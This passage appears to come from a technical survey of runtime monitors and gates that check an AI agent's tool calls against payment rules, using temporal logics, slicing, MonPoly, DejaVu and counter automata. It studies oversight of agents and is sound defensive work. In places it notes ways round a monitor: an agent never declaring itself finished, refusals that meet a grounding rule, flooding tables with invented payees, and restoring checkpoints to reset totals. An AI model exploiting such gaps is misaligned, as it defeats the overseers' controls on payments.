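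If the monitor treats every pause as the end of the session, it records a violation of R4 whenever the assistant stops to ask a question between a payment and its receipt, but if it never treats a pause as the end, a receipt can stay outstanding forever without a violation. Ordinary software can decide when a session has ended by using a fixed rule, such as closing it after 24 hours without an event. The language model should not make this decision, because an agent that never declared itself finished could never break R4.

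Restarting the monitor at each pause would do more harm, because it would affect the safety properties too. A new monitor for R3 would have no record that the user had revoked access, so the assistant could pay again after the pause. Under R2, every payee's total would return to zero. R1 would become too strict and require a second approval. If a session can resume, the monitor's state has to be saved with it. This takes little storage for these rules, since the state is one automaton state or one remaining formula for each rule, plus the running totals for R2.

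Some pending obligations can still be met at the end of the session. For each one, the software of Xiao and colleagues sends the agent a message requesting the missing action, and records a failure only if the agent does not perform it. After e6, the assistant would get a reminder that a receipt is outstanding. Whether a gate can compel the action is a separate question about enforcement.

*MENTOR* separates safety requirements from obligations, and an obligation can require a successful outcome, so a failed booking attempt does not count as a booking. Similarly, the atom "receipt" in R4 should be true only when the tool's result confirms that the receipt was sent. The monitor must then wait for the result before it clears the obligation, and if the session closes between the call and the result, the obligation remains open.

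### Deadlines in steps or in time

An operator who doesn't want to depend on the end of the session can replace "eventually" with a deadline. For example, one of the two events after each payment must be a receipt:

G(send → Xw(receipt ∨ Xw receipt))

In the example, e3 meets the deadline for the payment at e2. The payment at e4 misses its deadline at e6, because neither e5 nor e6 is a receipt. The rule is then permanently violated, while R4 is still only currently violated.

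The new rule is a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a payment followed immediately by two events that are not receipts. The prefix that ends with the second of these events already violates the rule, and later events cannot undo the violation. The same proof works for a deadline of any fixed number of steps. Like the proof for the rule that requires an immediate receipt, it depends on weak next, under which a session that ends before the deadline does not violate the rule.

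A deadline counted in steps may have little to do with how long the payee waits, because an agent can take ten steps in a few seconds or spend an hour on one. Steps can also pass before the agent can act. If the user approved two more payees right after a payment, the two-event deadline would expire before the assistant's next call. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by counting only the agent's own actions as steps.

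Checking a deadline measured in time requires timestamps. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) writes such rules as G(α → F≤δ β), which means that β must follow α within δ seconds. The rules cover duties of pilots and controllers, such as reading back an instruction. The temporal checks gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 synthetic situations. On real traffic, the complete system, which must first turn radio speech into events, scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. This suggests that checking the deadlines is easier than extracting the events from speech.

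*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains how a time bound changes the kind of rule being monitored. An unbounded response can always come later, but time advances whatever the system does, so a bounded response eventually becomes impossible. *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, by Ouaknine and Worrell, accordingly includes time-bounded response in a logic for safety properties. In practice, the monitor needs a timer that adds an event when the deadline expires. Otherwise, if the assistant pays and then produces no further events for ten minutes, a monitor that only reacts to events would not notice the missed deadline until the next one.

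A step deadline counts no steps while the session is suspended, so a receipt can be a day late without violating it. A time deadline keeps running during a pause, so the assistant can miss it without having had a chance to act. The time deadline is still the better match if the operator cares about how long the payee waits.

Any deadline also forbids sessions that R4 allows. If the assistant sent receipts to A and B after e6, the session would satisfy R4 but not the two-event rule. An end-of-session check keeps R4's meaning and doesn't require choosing a deadline, but it finds the missing receipt only after the session has ended.

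The two remedies can be combined. The two-event rule and R4 together are equivalent to the strong-next version, G(send → X(receipt ∨ X receipt)), which requires a receipt within two events of each send and before the session ends. Amjad and colleagues re-prove a classic theorem that every property of infinite traces can be split in a similar way, into a safety property and a liveness property, where a liveness property is one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. For the receipts, the monitor can check the deadline after each event and only has to leave R4 until the session ends.

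## How does a monitor keep track of which file, payee or order an event concerns?

The monitors described so far miss the unapproved payment to B at e5 because their atoms do not record which payee an event concerns. Havelund recalls in a survey chapter on this problem that very early runtime verification systems processed only event names. Practical rules also depend on the data in events.

The same gap appears in work on agents. The generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues leave out the arguments of each call. In one recorded session, an agent searches a database, reads, asks for confirmation and deletes something, but the monitor receives only "approval" and then "destructive action", so approval to delete one file also allows the agent to delete any other file in the session.

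### Traces with values

A data word is a sequence of pairs, each made of a letter from a finite alphabet, such as a tool name, and a value from an infinite set, such as a payee. Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, allow only one operation on the values, a test for equality. Without the amounts, the example trace is the data word

(approve, A) (send, A) (receipt, A) (send, A) (send, B) (send, A).

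A finite automaton that reads only tool names cannot check R1. It receives "approve, send" both when the assistant pays the approved payee and when it pays somebody else, so it must give both traces the same verdict. Using a separate letter for each payee helps only if the list of payees is fixed. With n payees, the user may have approved any of 2^n sets, and the automaton needs a different state for each, because for any two sets there is a payment that R1 allows after one and forbids after the other. Twenty payees require more than a million states, and no finite automaton is large enough if the number of payees has no limit.

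First-order temporal logic adds variables and quantifiers, where ∀p means "for every value p" and ∃p means "for some value p". With the past operator O ("once"), R1 becomes

G ∀p (send(p) → O approve(p)).

At e2, e4 and e6, this formula requires an earlier approval of A, which e1 supplies. At e5 it requires an earlier approval of B, but there is none, so the formula is false. R4 becomes G ∀p (send(p) → F receipt(p)), so a receipt to A no longer counts as the missing receipt to B. R3 needs no variable because a revocation covers every payee. R2 needs both a variable and a sum.

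### One small monitor per payee

The quantified R1 can reuse the three-state automaton from the propositional version. Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, divide the trace into slices and run a separate copy of the automaton on each. The slice for a payee contains the events that concern that payee. Events that name no payee, such as a revocation, go into every slice. The example has two slices:

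- A: approve, send, receipt, send, send (e1, e2, e3, e4, e6)
- B: send (e5)

The copy for A moves to its approved state at e1 and stays there. At e5 the software creates a copy for B. That copy's first input is a payment, so it moves straight from the waiting state to the broken state. Each payee therefore gets a separate verdict, permanently satisfied for A and permanently violated for B. Roşu and Chen give an example with the same form as R1, in which a server must authenticate each key before using it. Their monitor reports a violation for one key at its first use, even though the server authenticates that key immediately afterwards.

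The algorithm reads the trace only once and passes each event to the copies it concerns. A new copy must account for earlier shared events. For example, if the operator also runs R3 on the slices and the user revokes access before B first appears, the copy for B must start in the "access revoked" state. An earlier version of JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java programs, could not handle such cases because it required the first event of every slice to name all the values involved. Roşu and Chen's algorithm removes this restriction.

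Slicing changes the meaning of rules that count steps. In the full trace, the payment at e4 misses its two-event deadline for a receipt at e6. In the slice for A, only one event has followed e4, so the deadline is still open. An operator may prefer the sliced version, since payments to B no longer count toward the deadline for A's receipt.

A rule can also involve several values. In a Java example from Roşu and Chen, a program must not use an iterator (a cursor that steps through a list) after the list has changed. The event for creating an iterator includes both the list and the iterator, but the events for changing the list and using the iterator include only one each. The algorithm combines these partial bindings so that the slice for each iterator includes the changes to its list.

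An agent system might forbid agents to read files that other agents wrote. This rule has three parameters: writer, reader and file. If agent 1 writes a file and agent 2 reads it, both events go into the slice for that writer, reader and file, where a read after a write is a violation. The automaton doesn't compare the two agents, so the software must discard slices in which the writer and reader are the same.

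Roşu and Chen allow parameters only at the front of a rule. This excludes, for example, a rule that two different managers must approve each payee:

G ∀p (send(p) → ∃m ∃m′ (m ≠ m′ ∧ O approve(m, p) ∧ O approve(m′, p)))

With one slice per payee, the automaton cannot determine whether two approvals came from the same manager. With one slice for each payee and pair of managers, it gives a verdict on every pair, although the rule needs only one pair to have approved. Roşu and Chen wanted to support any language for the small rule, including grammars that no finite automaton can check, so their method assumes nothing about that rule's syntax and cannot place a parameter inside it. They add that many other approaches also exclude nested parameters because they are harder to understand and slow the monitor down.

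### Storing a value and comparing it later

A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers. It can store an event's value in a register and later test whether another event has the same value. Kaminski and Francez introduced the idea in the 1990s. In the example, an automaton with one register stores A at e1. The payments at e2 and e4 match the stored value, but the payment at e5 does not, so the automaton reports a violation.

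This works only as long as the user approves one payee. If a deterministic automaton has k registers and the user approves k + 1 payees, at least one approved payee is not in any register. The automaton then cannot distinguish a payment to that payee from a payment to an unapproved one, so no fixed number of registers is enough for R1.

Registers are better suited to finding violations of R4. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which payment will never get a receipt, store its payee, and check that no later receipt has the same payee. If the example ends at e6, the automaton succeeds by guessing e5 and storing B. One register is enough however many payees there are, because a single bad payment violates the rule. Accepting exactly the traces without a violation can be impossible. For example, one register suffices to find two events with the same value, but Demri and Lazić note that no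 nondeterministic register automaton reading forwards can accept exactly the traces in which all values differ.

Demri and Lazić bring registers into temporal logic with the freeze quantifier. The symbol ↓ stores the current value, and ↑ is true at an event whose value equals the stored one. R1 becomes

G(send → ↓ O(approve ∧ ↑)).

At e5 the formula stores B and looks back for an approval with the same value. The only approval is for A, so the formula is false. The formula needs only one register because it starts from the payment and searches the past, whereas the automaton had to store every approval in case a payment followed. The monitor must still store the approved payees to carry out that search.

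Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, combine the freeze quantifier with time limits. In their example, a customer who makes a transaction above a threshold, such as $2,000, may not make any other transaction for three days. The formula stores the customer's identity in a register at the large transaction and compares it with the identity in later transactions. They describe freezing as a weak form of ordinary quantification. Since a register holds exactly one value at any time, "for every value in the register" and "for some value in the register" mean the same thing.

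### Tables of values

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has ordinary quantifiers and allows a time interval on each temporal operator. If approvals expired after 24 hours, R1 would be written G ∀p (send(p) → O[0,24h] approve(p)). *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a widely used monitor for this logic.

MonPoly looks for violations, so it evaluates the negation of the rule. For R1 without the time limit, the negation is send(p) ∧ ¬O approve(p). It has no outer G because MonPoly evaluates the formula at every event, and no quantifier because MonPoly should report which values of p violate the rule. At each event, MonPoly computes a table of the values that satisfy each part of the formula, starting with the smallest parts.

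| Event | send(p) | O approve(p) | send(p) ∧ ¬O approve(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 approve(A) | none | A | none |
| e2 send_money(A,200) | A | A | none |
| e3 send_receipt(A) | none | A | none |
| e4 send_money(A,250) | A | A | none |
| e5 send_money(B,40) | B | A | B |
| e6 send_money(A,100) | A | A | none |

MonPoly keeps the table for O approve(p) from one event to the next and adds a row for each approval. The last column lists the payees in the send column who have not yet been approved. At e5 it contains B, so MonPoly reports B and the event's position in the trace.

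If a rule involves several values, MonPoly joins tables as a database does. The violations of the rule about files are the rows that satisfy

read(r, f) ∧ O write(w, f) ∧ ¬(r = w).

Suppose agent 1 has written the file "notes" and agent 2 has written "plan", and agent 2 now reads "notes". MonPoly matches the read with past writes to the same file and produces a row with agent 2 as reader, "notes" as file and agent 1 as writer. Because the reader and writer differ, the row stays in the table and the report lists both agents. MonPoly can handle the rule about two managers just as easily, because quantifiers can appear inside the formula.

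MonPoly does not accept R4 as written, because future operators must have a time bound. It accepts a deadline, such as F[0,10min] receipt(p), but delays the verdict on each payment until it has read the events that could contain the receipt. Google and MonPoly's developers used it to check over 26 billion events, recorded over two years, by dividing the logs into slices and running a separate copy on each.

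### Keeping the tables finite

Negation can make a table infinite. After e1, every possible payee name except A satisfies ¬O approve(p). The table for send(p) ∧ ¬O approve(p) stays finite because send(p) supplies finitely many rows and the negated part only removes some of them.

MonPoly therefore accepts only formulas in which every intermediate table is finite. It checks this condition, known in database theory as the safe-range restriction, before monitoring starts. A negated part with free variables must be combined with a part that supplies finitely many values for them, as in φ ∧ ¬ψ. If a formula fails, MonPoly prints the part that caused the problem.

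A formula can fail this check even if its negation passes. For example, send(p) → O approve(p) is true for every payee the assistant is not paying, so its table is infinite. The table of violations is finite, which is another reason to monitor the negation.

Sometimes the negation fails too. In an example from the MonPoly developers, a manager must approve any published report within six days. If the monitor must output both the report and the manager, an unapproved report violates the rule with every conceivable manager, so the table is infinite. The operator can write "some manager approves the report" inside the formula, which leaves only the report as a column.

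The restriction comes from storing finite tables rather than from MFOTL itself. The original algorithm, from Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues' *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (2008), represents possibly infinite tables by automata and allows unrestricted negation. The MonPoly developers report that this version is significantly slower. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) widens the class of formulas that VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, can handle. It also describes an alternative that translates a database query into two safe ones. One tests whether the original has infinitely many answers, and the other returns the answers if there are finitely many.

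### Sets as decision diagrams

DejaVu, a monitor for first-order rules about the past, represents sets of values as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph used to check whether a value belongs to a set by testing the bits of the value's code one at a time. Suppose payee A has the code 00, payee B gets 01 when it first appears, and 11 stands for every payee that has not appeared yet. If only A is approved, the BDD for the approved payees returns true only when both bits are 0.

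Negating the diagram swaps its "yes" and "no" answers, so the payees without approval are 01, 10 and 11, where 11 stands for infinitely many names. At e5 the assistant pays 01. DejaVu intersects {01} with the set of unapproved payees, which leaves 01, so B violates R1. DejaVu can handle infinite sets as long as their diagrams are finite, so it does not need the safe-range restriction. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) also point out in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* that DejaVu's diagrams represent infinitely many assignments of values to variables.

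DejaVu's main limits are that it has no future operators and, as Kekatos and colleagues note, supports time windows only in an extended version. The restriction to the past may or may not reduce what rules can express. In the report version of their 2008 paper, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues left open whether the past-only part of MFOTL is as expressive as the part that also has bounded future operators.

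The techniques differ most when a rule involves several values.

| Technique | One value, as in R1 | Several values at once | Negation | Time windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | yes | yes, but quantified only at the front | within the small rule | if the language of the small rule has them |
| Register automata | only for a limited number of stored values | one register for each | not always possible to negate a rule | not in the basic form |
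| Freeze quantifier | yes | one register for each | yes | in metric versions |
| MFOTL with MonPoly | yes | yes, with nested quantifiers | safe-range only | yes |
| DejaVu | yes | yes, with nested quantifiers | yes | only in the timed extension |

Slicing is enough for R1 and is the simplest method to build. Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly because their rules combine arbitrary payee and recipient names with time windows. They regard two engines as interchangeable when both can express the rule. In one of their tests, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu flagged the same sessions. They consider monitors built for streams of numbers, such as TeSSLa, weaker at joining events on arbitrary names.

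### What becomes undecidable

Software can always decide whether a set of rules without data is contradictory, that is, whether no trace satisfies all of them. This question can be undecidable when the rules involve data, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every formula.

Demri and Lazić show that satisfiability over finite data words is decidable for formulas with the freeze quantifier that use one register and only future operators, though the time required can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. Adding a second register or past operators, or allowing infinite data words, makes the problem undecidable. The freeze form of R1 uses a past operator, so it belongs to a logic whose satisfiability problem is undecidable, although R1 itself is clearly satisfiable.

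The proof uses counter machines, which are simple programs that add to, subtract from and test a few counters, and can compute anything a computer can. In outline, a data word can record a run of such a machine by giving each addition a new value that the matching subtraction repeats. A formula with one register and only future operators can require a later subtraction for every addition, but not an earlier addition for every subtraction, so the counters it describes may increase without a recorded addition. Machines with this fault are weak enough for an algorithm to analyse. A past operator removes the fault by requiring the earlier addition, just as R1 requires an earlier approval with the same value for every payment.

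For nondeterministic register automata that read forwards, an algorithm can decide whether any trace is accepted, but not whether every trace is.

Other restrictions make the question decidable again. Artale and colleagues show that satisfiability on finite traces is decidable for first-order temporal formulas with only one variable. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it may need exponential memory, but the complexity falls to NEXPTIME if the trace length is bounded. R1 fits this class when written as ∀p ((¬send(p)) W approve(p)). The result also covers formulas with two variables, provided that each temporal operator applies to a part with at most one free variable. The rule about files falls outside this class because its temporal part has two free variables, the writer and the file.

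A monitor can still check R1 on one observed trace, because the trace has finitely many events and values and the monitor can try every value in the formula. If a rule has k variables and the trace contains m values, the monitor needs to try at most m^k combinations, each with an ordinary check of a finite trace. For R1 on the example, that means two checks of six events. Satisfiability, by contrast, concerns every possible trace, including traces with any number of new values.

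Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, show that anticipatory monitoring, which considers every possible continuation of the observed trace, is at least as hard as satisfiability. Suppose a monitor checks X φ, which requires φ to hold at the next event. After one event, X φ is permanently violated exactly when no trace satisfies φ. A monitor that always recognised permanent violations would therefore decide satisfiability, which is impossible if the logic's satisfiability problem is undecidable.

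Bauer, Küster and Vegliach instead build a monitor whose final verdicts are always correct, though it may miss some. Gianola and colleagues point out that MonPoly and DejaVu also do not anticipate violations. This is not a drawback for R1, because an unapproved payment is a violation as soon as it occurs.

For other rules, it can matter whether the monitor considers how the trace could continue. Gianola and colleagues describe an agent that always bookmarks the cheapest concert ticket offered so far, under a rule that it must end up with one particular ticket priced at 100 euros. Once the agent bookmarks a cheaper ticket, it can never return to the 100-euro one, so the rule is permanently violated. A monitor that evaluates only the observed trace doesn't report the failure until the trace ends. Gianola and colleagues give an anticipatory method for formulas without quantifiers, and prove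 that it always reaches an answer for some useful combinations of arithmetic and database lookups.

### Values that have not appeared yet

The simplest way to evaluate a quantifier is to collect the relevant values from the trace and insert each into the formula. Elkoussy and Perez call this eager instantiation. In the trace e1 to e4, the only payee is A, so their method would check R1 for A alone and find it true. For e1 to e5, it would check A and B, and find R1 false for B. A gate appends the proposed call to the trace before checking, so it would check B before the payment is made and could stop it.

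If the trace contains no relevant values, a "for every" condition is automatically true and a "for some" condition is automatically false. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this with a rule that every file, name or number in an agent's answer must have appeared in a tool result. An agent that refuses to answer mentions none of these, so it satisfies the rule. When they told the language model Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence, correct answers that met the rule rose from 0% to 3.4% of runs, while incorrect answers that met it, mostly refusals, rose from 1.6% to 9.7%.

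Eager instantiation can also give a misleading final verdict on an unfinished trace. After e1, R1 is permanently satisfied for A, the only payee so far. A monitor that combined the verdicts for known payees would report the whole rule as permanently satisfied and could stop checking before the payment to B. The correct verdict is "currently satisfied", which can't become permanent while the session continues because a new payee may always appear. Rules with "for some" have the reverse problem. A rule that some payee must get a receipt may be false for every known payee, but a receipt to a new payee could still satisfy it.

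Bauer, Küster and Vegliach restrict quantifiers to values in the current event, so the monitor never has to try values that have not appeared in an event. This restriction makes some rules impossible to state, such as a rule about all phone numbers that are not in a contact list.

A monitor based on slices can keep one extra copy of the automaton for an unnamed payee. This copy reads only the shared events, such as revocations. After e1, it is still in the waiting state for R1, where a payment would violate the rule. This shows that the rule as a whole is not yet permanently satisfied. When B appears, the monitor duplicates the extra copy and assigns the duplicate to B. The code 11 serves the same purpose in the decision diagrams.

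One copy can represent every unseen payee because R1 only tests whether two names are equal, and nothing in the trace distinguishes one unseen name from another. The ticket rule also compares prices, so a new ticket at 90 euros has a different effect from one at 110. Gianola and colleagues therefore keep the facts about known tickets fixed and let each continuation add new tickets with their own prices.

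## How much must the monitor remember, and what do sums and limits cost?

R2 limits each payee to 500 in a session, so its monitor needs one running total per payee. R2 is a safety property, so the monitor can find every violation from these totals without considering what might happen later.

Other rules about sums do depend on the future. Suppose the user owes A 500, so the total sent to A must be exactly 500 when the session ends. After e4 the total is 450, so the rule is currently violated, but a payment of 50 would satisfy it. After e6 the total is 550. Payments are always positive, so the total can't return to 500, and the rule is permanently violated. To report this at e6, a monitor has to reason about arithmetic as well as the order of events.

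### Comparisons as plain atoms

On a finite trace, the new rule is FG exact, where the atom "exact" is true when A's total equals 500. Its automaton has two states, one for traces whose last event makes "exact" true and one for all others. The automaton does not link the atom's value at one event to its value at the next, so each state can reach the other. The monitor therefore wrongly reports "currently violated" after e6 and after every later event in the session.

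Winkler and colleagues give a similar example, in which a number x must rise at every event and must equal 2 at some point. If x jumps from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied. The automaton still has a path to an accepting state through an event where x is 2, but x would have to fall to take that path.

Xiao and colleagues designed their software to keep its counters outside the formula, so the formula uses only plain atoms. This does not delay detection for R2, because G ¬over_limit is permanently violated at the first event where over_limit is true. For the exact total, their monitor would report a failure only at the end of the session. An operator could repair this rule by hand, by adding a requirement that A's total never exceed 500, but less obvious rules need an automatic method.

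### Working backwards from a successful end

Gianola and colleagues provide such a method for LTLf modulo theories, a logic that replaces atoms with statements about data. These statements can use arithmetic and database lookups. "Modulo theories" means that a background theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and <. A program called an SMT solver checks whether statements containing these symbols can be true. Formulas can also use ◁ to refer to a variable's previous value. If "total" is the amount paid to A so far, ◁total ≤ total means that the amount has not fallen since the previous event.

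For each automaton state, the method computes a condition on the current data under which some continuation succeeds. It starts from the accepting states and works backwards, an operation called regression. With the exact-total rule and the assumption that the total never falls, regression goes as follows:

1. The session can end successfully now if total = 500.
2. It can succeed after one more event if some next value n satisfies total ≤ n and n = 500. This simplifies to total ≤ 500.
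3. It can succeed after two more events if some next value n satisfies total ≤ n and n ≤ 500. This also simplifies to total ≤ 500, so further steps add nothing.

The software does this calculation once. During the session, the monitor only inserts the current total into the condition. At e4 the total is 450, which meets the condition, so the rule is currently violated. At e6 the total has reached 550, which fails the condition, so the rule is permanently violated. A second calculation, starting from the rejecting states, separates current from permanent satisfaction in the same way.

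Gianola and colleagues give the example of an agent that bookmarks the cheapest concert ticket offered so far. The formula has two variables, the offered ticket t and the bookmarked ticket b, and two functions that look up a ticket's price and concert. The agent must switch its bookmark to t if t is for the right concert and either no bookmark exists or price(t) < price(◁b). Otherwise it must keep its bookmark. Another condition, FG(b = t123), requires the agent to end up with ticket t123.

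Regression shows that the agent can still succeed only if t123 is already the bookmark, or if t123 is for the right concert and costs less than the current bookmark (if any). In one trace, the agent receives suitable offers at 100, 110 and 95 and ends with the 95 ticket as its bookmark. The rule is then currently violated if t123 costs 80 and permanently violated if it costs 100.

Each backward step introduces a condition of the form "some next value exists". The method has to remove this quantifier, as steps 2 and 3 did, to keep the conditions simple enough to compare. Standard algorithms do this for linear arithmetic. Database lookups are harder, because whether a ticket cheaper than 95 exists depends on the tickets in the database. Since a continuation may add new tickets, the monitor must check whether some larger database could contain a cheaper one.

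Gianola and colleagues therefore use a model completion, which is roughly a theory of databases that already contain everything one could consistently add. Every ordinary database fits inside one of these larger ones. If prices can be any number, "some ticket is cheaper than b" is always true in the larger database, so the quantifier can be removed. They prove that the verdicts are correct for the original database.

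The method keeps facts about known items fixed, so it cannot handle updates such as a new price for an old ticket. Gianola and colleagues leave these updates to future work. A payee's running total changes with every payment, so an operator could not treat it as a fixed fact in the database. Running a separate copy of the monitor for each payee, with "total" as a variable, would avoid this problem.

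### When the calculation never ends

In the example, regression stopped because a condition repeated. If A's total instead had to rise by exactly 1 at every event, working backwards from 500 would give 499, 498, 497 and so on, and no condition would ever repeat. A person can see that success is possible from any whole number up to 500, but the procedure never reaches that summary.

No algorithm can avoid such failures for every rule. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) adds linear arithmetic to LTLf and lets formulas compare values at different events. It proves that some formulas in this logic have no monitor that always gives the correct four-valued verdict.

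Their proof, like the one for the freeze quantifier, uses counter machines. Machines with only two counters are already so powerful that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one halts. A temporal formula can describe such a machine's run, with one event per instruction. For example, "at line 3, add 1 to the first counter and go to line 7" becomes

G(line = 3 → (line′ = 7 ∧ x′ = x + 1 ∧ y′ = y)),

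where a prime marks the value at the next event. If the formula also fixes the starting values and requires the run to reach the halting line, a trace satisfies it exactly when the machine halts. The rest of the argument, which turns a monitor into a test for satisfiability, is the same as for first-order rules.

Felli and colleagues show that monitoring is always possible if each arithmetic statement concerns a single event. Comparisons between events can remove this guarantee, but Gianola and colleagues identify classes that allow such comparisons and still guarantee that regression ends.

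| Class | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic lookups | No arithmetic, and no chain of lookups returns to the same type of item | A ticket leads to a concert, but a concert never leads back to a ticket |
| Acyclic lookups with comparisons | Numbers may be compared but not added, and no lookup takes a number as input | The ticket rule |
| Locally finite lookups | Chains may return to the same type, but they produce only finitely many different results | The spouse of a person's spouse is that person |
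| Bounded lookback | Links between values at different events form chains of limited length | Not the ticket rule, which may compare any number of tickets |

The first three restrictions work because they leave only finitely many different conditions. A lookup from each employee to a manager, who is also an employee, would violate the first restriction because it can be repeated without end, giving the manager's manager, that person's manager and so on. Under bounded lookback, each condition depends on a limited number of earlier values, even if the rule uses addition.

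The exact-total rule belongs to the class with comparisons because the only assumption about payments is that they never lower the total. If the bank also rejected payments below 100, A's total could never go from 450 to exactly 500. The monitor would miss this permanent violation because 450 still meets the condition total ≤ 500, but any permanent violation it did report would be correct.

Including the minimum payment requires addition, because each new total must either equal the previous total or exceed it by at least 100. This puts the rule outside the class with comparisons. Regression still ends, with the condition that the total is at most 400 or exactly 500. Regression is therefore guaranteed to end for rules in the classes, but it also ends for some rules outside them.

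Most of the work happens before monitoring starts. In the hardest test of Gianola and colleagues' prototype, preparation took about 92% of the total time and monitoring five traces took about 1%. The progression method of Winkler and colleagues skips the preparation and uses a solver to check the actual values after each event. On formulas with arithmetic, it was faster than the automaton method and handled more test cases.

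### A counter for every payee

R2 needs a total for every payee, including payees who first appear during the session. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) models such rules with keyed-counter automata, which have finitely many states, a fixed number of registers and a table with one counter per key, each starting at 0. For R2, the keys are payees. The automaton adds each payment to its payee's counter and moves to a "violated" state if the result exceeds 500.

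Ray, who also uses these automata to characterise which rules a gate can enforce, asks whether software can tell in advance if a rule will ever reject anything. This check would be useful to rule writers, because a rule that never rejects anything probably contains a mistake. No algorithm can perform it for automata with a zero test and two counters that can both rise and fall, because such an automaton can simulate a two-counter machine, one instruction per event, and reject the trace if the machine halts.

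The check becomes possible, in PSPACE, if counters never decrease and the rule meets some further conditions. An event about one payee may read and change only that payee's counters and a fixed number of counters kept for the whole session. Each test must compare a single counter, with or without the current amount added, with a constant. Separate parts of the rule set must not read each other's state.

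Ray also forbids comparisons between counters, because two counters that only increase can simulate one that also decreases. One counts the additions and the other the subtractions, and the simulated counter is zero when the two are equal.

Ray's proof first limits the values a counter can take. R2 compares totals only with 500, and totals never fall, so all totals above 500 have the same effect and the automaton can store them all as 501. After e6, A's counter would hold 501 instead of 550. This technique, called saturation, leaves 502 possible values, which fit in nine bits.

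The proof then reduces any number of payees to one. If a trace breaks R2, it still does after we delete all payments except those to the first payee whose total exceeds 500. In the example, deleting e5 leaves A's total at 550. So if any trace can break the rule, a trace with a single payee can, and the software needs to examine only one counter with 502 values.

Refunds would invalidate the saturation step. The value 501 could stand for 550 or 650, and a refund of 100 would reduce these to 450 and 550, which are on opposite sides of the limit. An operator who subtracts refunds must therefore store exact totals and loses Ray's guarantee. That alone does not make the check impossible for R2, because the impossibility proof needs two counters that can decrease and that control the same program. A gate can also enforce a rule that cannot be analyzed in advance, because it only has to update its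 counters for the events that occur.

### Memory in long sessions

The table shows what a monitor needs to store for rules with payees or files.

| Rule | Stored information | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| R3 | One bit for revocation | Nothing |
| R1 | The approved payees | Approved payees |
| R2 | A total for each payee | Payees who received money |
| R4 | The payees who are owed a receipt | Outstanding receipts |
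| R1, if approvals expire after 24 hours | The latest approval time for each payee | Payees approved in the last 24 hours |
| No agent reads a file that another agent wrote | Up to two writers for each file | Files written |

The monitor needs to store at most two writers per file, because any reader must differ from at least one of them. None of these tables grows with the number of events alone, so a thousand payments to A require no more memory than one.

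Enforcing one rule can also limit the memory needed to check another. If a gate enforces R1, only approved payees receive money, so the table for R2 can't have more entries than the list of approved payees. This assumes that blocked calls add no entries. Otherwise, an attacker could fill the table by making the agent propose payments to thousands of invented names. Xiao and colleagues remove a rejected call from the monitored trace, along with its counter updates. If their gate blocked e6, A's total would remain at 450.

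Time windows let a monitor discard old data, but some windows take more resources than others. For a limit of 500 per payee per day, Ray adds the date to the key. Payments to A on Monday and Tuesday then have separate counters that both start at 0, so no counter ever has to decrease. The date must come from a trusted clock. The monitor can delete Monday's counters once the clock can no longer return to Monday.

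A daily limit of 500 allows a payee to receive 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after it. A limit of 500 in any 24 hours prevents this, but the monitor then has to store the time and amount of each payment from the last 24 hours, because payments leave the window one at a time. Its memory grows with the number of payments in the window. The sum can also fall as payments leave, which puts the rule outside Ray's decidable class.

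The time per event can stay small even in a long session. Ray keeps the counters in a balanced search tree, where finding a payee among a million takes about twenty comparisons. Xiao and colleagues' monitor updates the formula that remains to be satisfied instead of rereading the trace, so its time per event does not depend on the length of the session. They measured 0.16 milliseconds per call. A monitor that reread the whole trace after each of 1,000 events would process 500,500 events.

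### Failed calls and changed limits

A monitor that keeps totals also needs a rule for when to count a payment. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for agent permissions with usage limits. Its monitor deducts from the limit before the tool runs and does not restore the amount if the call fails.

Suppose the connection to the bank breaks during e4, so nobody knows whether A received the 250. If the monitor counts the payment, A can't receive more than 500, though the gate may later block a legitimate payment. If the monitor doesn't count it, the gate would allow another 300, and A would have received 750 if the 250 did arrive.

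Changing a limit can also have unexpected effects, even if the change only extends a permission. In an example from *Agenra*, an agent may delete files A and B once each. The monitor searches a list of two permissions in order, and the first covers one deletion of B while the second covers one deletion of A. If an operator extends the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A twice, which the original list did not allow.

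Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues test for such losses by comparing the old and new counters step by step. If the new permissions can match every deduction that the old ones allowed, the agent can still complete every task it could before. In a test on 51 policy changes that they wrote, their checks approved all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that did not. A change that preserves every task can still be unsafe, however, since a higher limit may also permit a harmful task.

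### Checkpoints, forks and restored sessions

Some agent software can save a session at a checkpoint and restore it later, fork a session into branches that continue separately, and merge branches. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies how these operations affect rules about tool calls.

Restoring the monitor's state together with the agent's would be a mistake. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint after e3, when A's total is 200. The assistant makes the payment at e4, which raises the total to 450, and then restores the checkpoint. If the monitor's total also went back to 200, the gate would allow another 300, and A would end up with 750. A revocation made after the checkpoint would also disappear, so the assistant could pay again despite R3.

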